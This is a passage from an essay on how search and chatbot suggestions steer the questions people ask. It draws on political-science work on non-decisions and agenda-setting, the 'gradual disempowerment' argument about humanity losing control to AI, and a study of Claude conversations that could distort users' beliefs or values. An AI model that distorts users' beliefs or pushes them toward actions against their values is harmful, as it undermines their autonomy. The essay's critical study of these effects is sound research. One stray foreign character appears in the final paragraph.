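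Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people can also exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up. They gave the example of a professor who plans to attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting but then says nothing. No vote takes place, so a researcher who counts votes will find no sign of conflict. They argued that researchers should look first at which issues the existing rules and values keep off the agenda. They and others came to call the result a *non-decision*.

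Critics such as Raymond Wolfinger objected that researchers can't observe a non-decision. A city council doesn't discuss most topics, usually because nobody cares about them. A researcher who picks one of these topics and blames a powerful group for its absence may only be showing their own view of what the council should discuss.

One answer was to compare places, as Matthew Crenson did with two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). East Chicago passed air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary and could discourage action through its reputation alone. The comparison reveals Gary's inaction, but the cities differed in other ways, so the company's power may not explain the whole delay.

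Researchers studying search suggestions can answer the critics better than Crenson could, because they can randomly assign who sees suggestions. He had no way to randomly assign a steel company to a city. Suppose 50 in 100 people ask whether to become vegan among those who see no suggestions, and 20 in 100 among those who do. Researchers can use the first group's logs to list the questions that dropped out, without deciding for themselves what people ought to have asked.

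The comparison with political power is limited. U.S. Steel had an obvious interest in avoiding pollution controls, but a completion may be on the list only because many people typed it, and it can displace other questions without benefiting anyone. $D$ measures the effect in both cases but isn't evidence of intent.

### What news coverage does to the agenda

Bhat and colleagues describe writing assistants as agenda-setting technologies, borrowing a term from research on the news. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced it in 1972, after interviewing 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues voters named as most important closely matched those that got the most news coverage, with a correlation above 0.9. But the correlation was across issues, and editors may have been covering what voters already cared about.

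Later experiments gave better evidence. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder (1982) had people watch edited evening newscasts for a week, some with extra stories on a problem such as weak national defence. Viewers generally came to think the problem they had heard more about was more important. They also gave more weight to how the president had handled it when judging his overall performance. In the same way, someone who has read three suggestions about iron might judge veganism mainly on health, even without clicking on any of them.

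This research makes it more plausible that suggestions influence people, but suggestions are harder for outsiders to inspect than news. Everyone can see a newspaper's front page, and rival papers can criticize what it leaves out. Search and chatbot suggestions can vary from person to person and disappear once the person leaves the page or chat. Outsiders therefore have no shared agenda to inspect unless the company keeps records of what it showed.

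### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) see small influences like these as part of a much larger danger. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system trying to seize power. They say economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill more of these roles, the institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

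They expect the losses to reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to defend their position through politics. They argue that, at the extreme, people could permanently lose the ability to influence events or even to meet their basic needs. They call this an existential catastrophe and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

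Suggestions are a small part of this argument. In their discussion of culture, Kulveit and colleagues say that AI already subtly guides what people create, for example by suggesting phrasings. The experiments on writing assistants support that claim fairly well. They show that suggestions can change what people write about and their opinions while most of those people feel in control, which fits the idea that human influence could weaken without anyone noticing.

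They also claim that AI will pursue existing incentives more effectively, including ones that are bad for people. Training a model to write suggestions that get clicks is a modest example, although Baidu's researchers kept their suggestions varied without losing clicks.

The evidence hardly bears on the rest of the argument. The experiments lasted minutes or weeks, and participants still did the searching, writing and deciding themselves. These studies can't show whether AI will replace most human labour, whether governments would then neglect their citizens, or whether people could reverse the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will be uninterrupted, and studies of suggestions can't test that assumption either.

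*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two of its four authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers a possible link between the two scales. It suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want before AI replaces anyone.

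The team searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even such low rates affect many people when a chatbot has millions of users. The rates also exclude most cases in which a person's question changes. For example, a person who asks whether to become vegan and leaves with an accurate, sensible meal plan might have no false beliefs and do nothing against their values.

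Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence directly, for example through the share of widely consumed content created mainly by people rather than AI systems. Like the override rate, this share doesn't capture AI's influence on what people choose to ask or write about. An article that a journalist writes alone would count as human even if a chatbot suggested the topic. Comparing the topics journalists choose with and without suggestions would measure that influence.

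### Something always frames the question

One objection is that outside influences shape every question. Family, school, newspapers and advertising all affect what people wonder about, and Taylor's librarians changed people's questions too. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own argument, since culture shapes the preferences they want institutions to serve. They reply that it still makes sense to ask how different cultural patterns affect people's welfare.

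The objection is correct that no group's questions are free of influence. Even an empty search box favours questions that people already have the words for. $D$ therefore compares one set of influences with another, and anyone who reports it should say which sets they compared.

The right comparison depends on what is being tested. Comparing against an empty box measures the effect of having suggestions at all. To judge a company's ranking, it is fairer to compare its list with the same suggestions in random order. If $D$ were 0.30 against an empty box and 0.05 against a shuffled list, most of the effect would seem to come from offering those suggestions in any order, and critics of the ranking would have a weak case. To judge a new AI-written list, the natural comparison is the older autocomplete.

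The number of people influenced also matters. A librarian who is fond of molds affects only the people who come to that desk, and other librarians have other interests, so their influences can balance out. If one search engine steers everyone toward the same question, that no longer happens. The influence of widely used software is therefore worth measuring even if each person feels no more pressure than they would at a library.

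### When suggestions widen the inquiry

Suggestions can also give people questions they are glad to have found. Someone who has thought only about animals might see a suggestion about vitamin B12. $D$ would count this as a shift just as it counts a loss, so researchers need a second measure to tell whether questions became more or less varied. One option is the *effective number* of questions:

$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_q P(q)^2}$$

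If people split evenly between two questions, $N$ is 2. If they split 80/20, it falls to about 1.5. Suppose that without suggestions 90% ask how to become vegan and 10% ask whether to, and that suggestions change this to 60/40. $D$ is 0.3 again, but $N$ rises from 1.2 to 1.9. Together, the two measures show whether suggestions concentrate people on one question or spread them out.

The variety of questions can also rise for each person while falling across the group. If a chatbot shows everyone the same three follow-up questions, each person may consider more than they would have alone, but everyone may end up considering the same few things. Someone who wants to become vegan could reasonably welcome this, though a newspaper editor looking for an angle nobody has covered might not. Researchers should therefore count the different questions each person asks as well as the different questions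 asked across the whole group.

### When people endorse the change

The hardest objection is that people may prefer the new question. Someone who meant to ask whether to become vegan might decide that "How could I eat less meat?" was the question they needed. It would be odd to call this a loss of control, and a good librarian would count it as a success.

Endorsement should carry a lot of weight, but asking people straight after the conversation isn't a reliable way to measure it. Sharma and colleagues found that rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. They also found that some people sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide. Only some users leave ratings,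 so the pattern may not hold for everyone.

Judging the result by the person's original aims avoids relying on a rating that the conversation may have influenced, but it can count a welcome change of mind as a loss. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares what people achieve with an AI adviser to what they could have achieved alone, measured by the goals they started with. By that standard, someone who wanted cheap dinners and came to care about animals is worse off if the dinners now cost more, however happy they are with the change. The paper leaves changes in goals to future work.

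Researchers could better judge whether a suggestion helped by asking people again a few weeks later. They would show each person the question they首 wrote at the start and the one they ended up asking, explain why the software had suggested it, and ask which they would rather have had answered. They could also show both questions to the group that received no suggestions, whose views the software hadn't recently influenced. If both groups preferred the new question, the suggestion probably helped. If only the people who had followed the suggestion preferred it, they may have learned something useful or grown attached to the question they were given. To tell which, the researchers would need to look at what those people had read in between.
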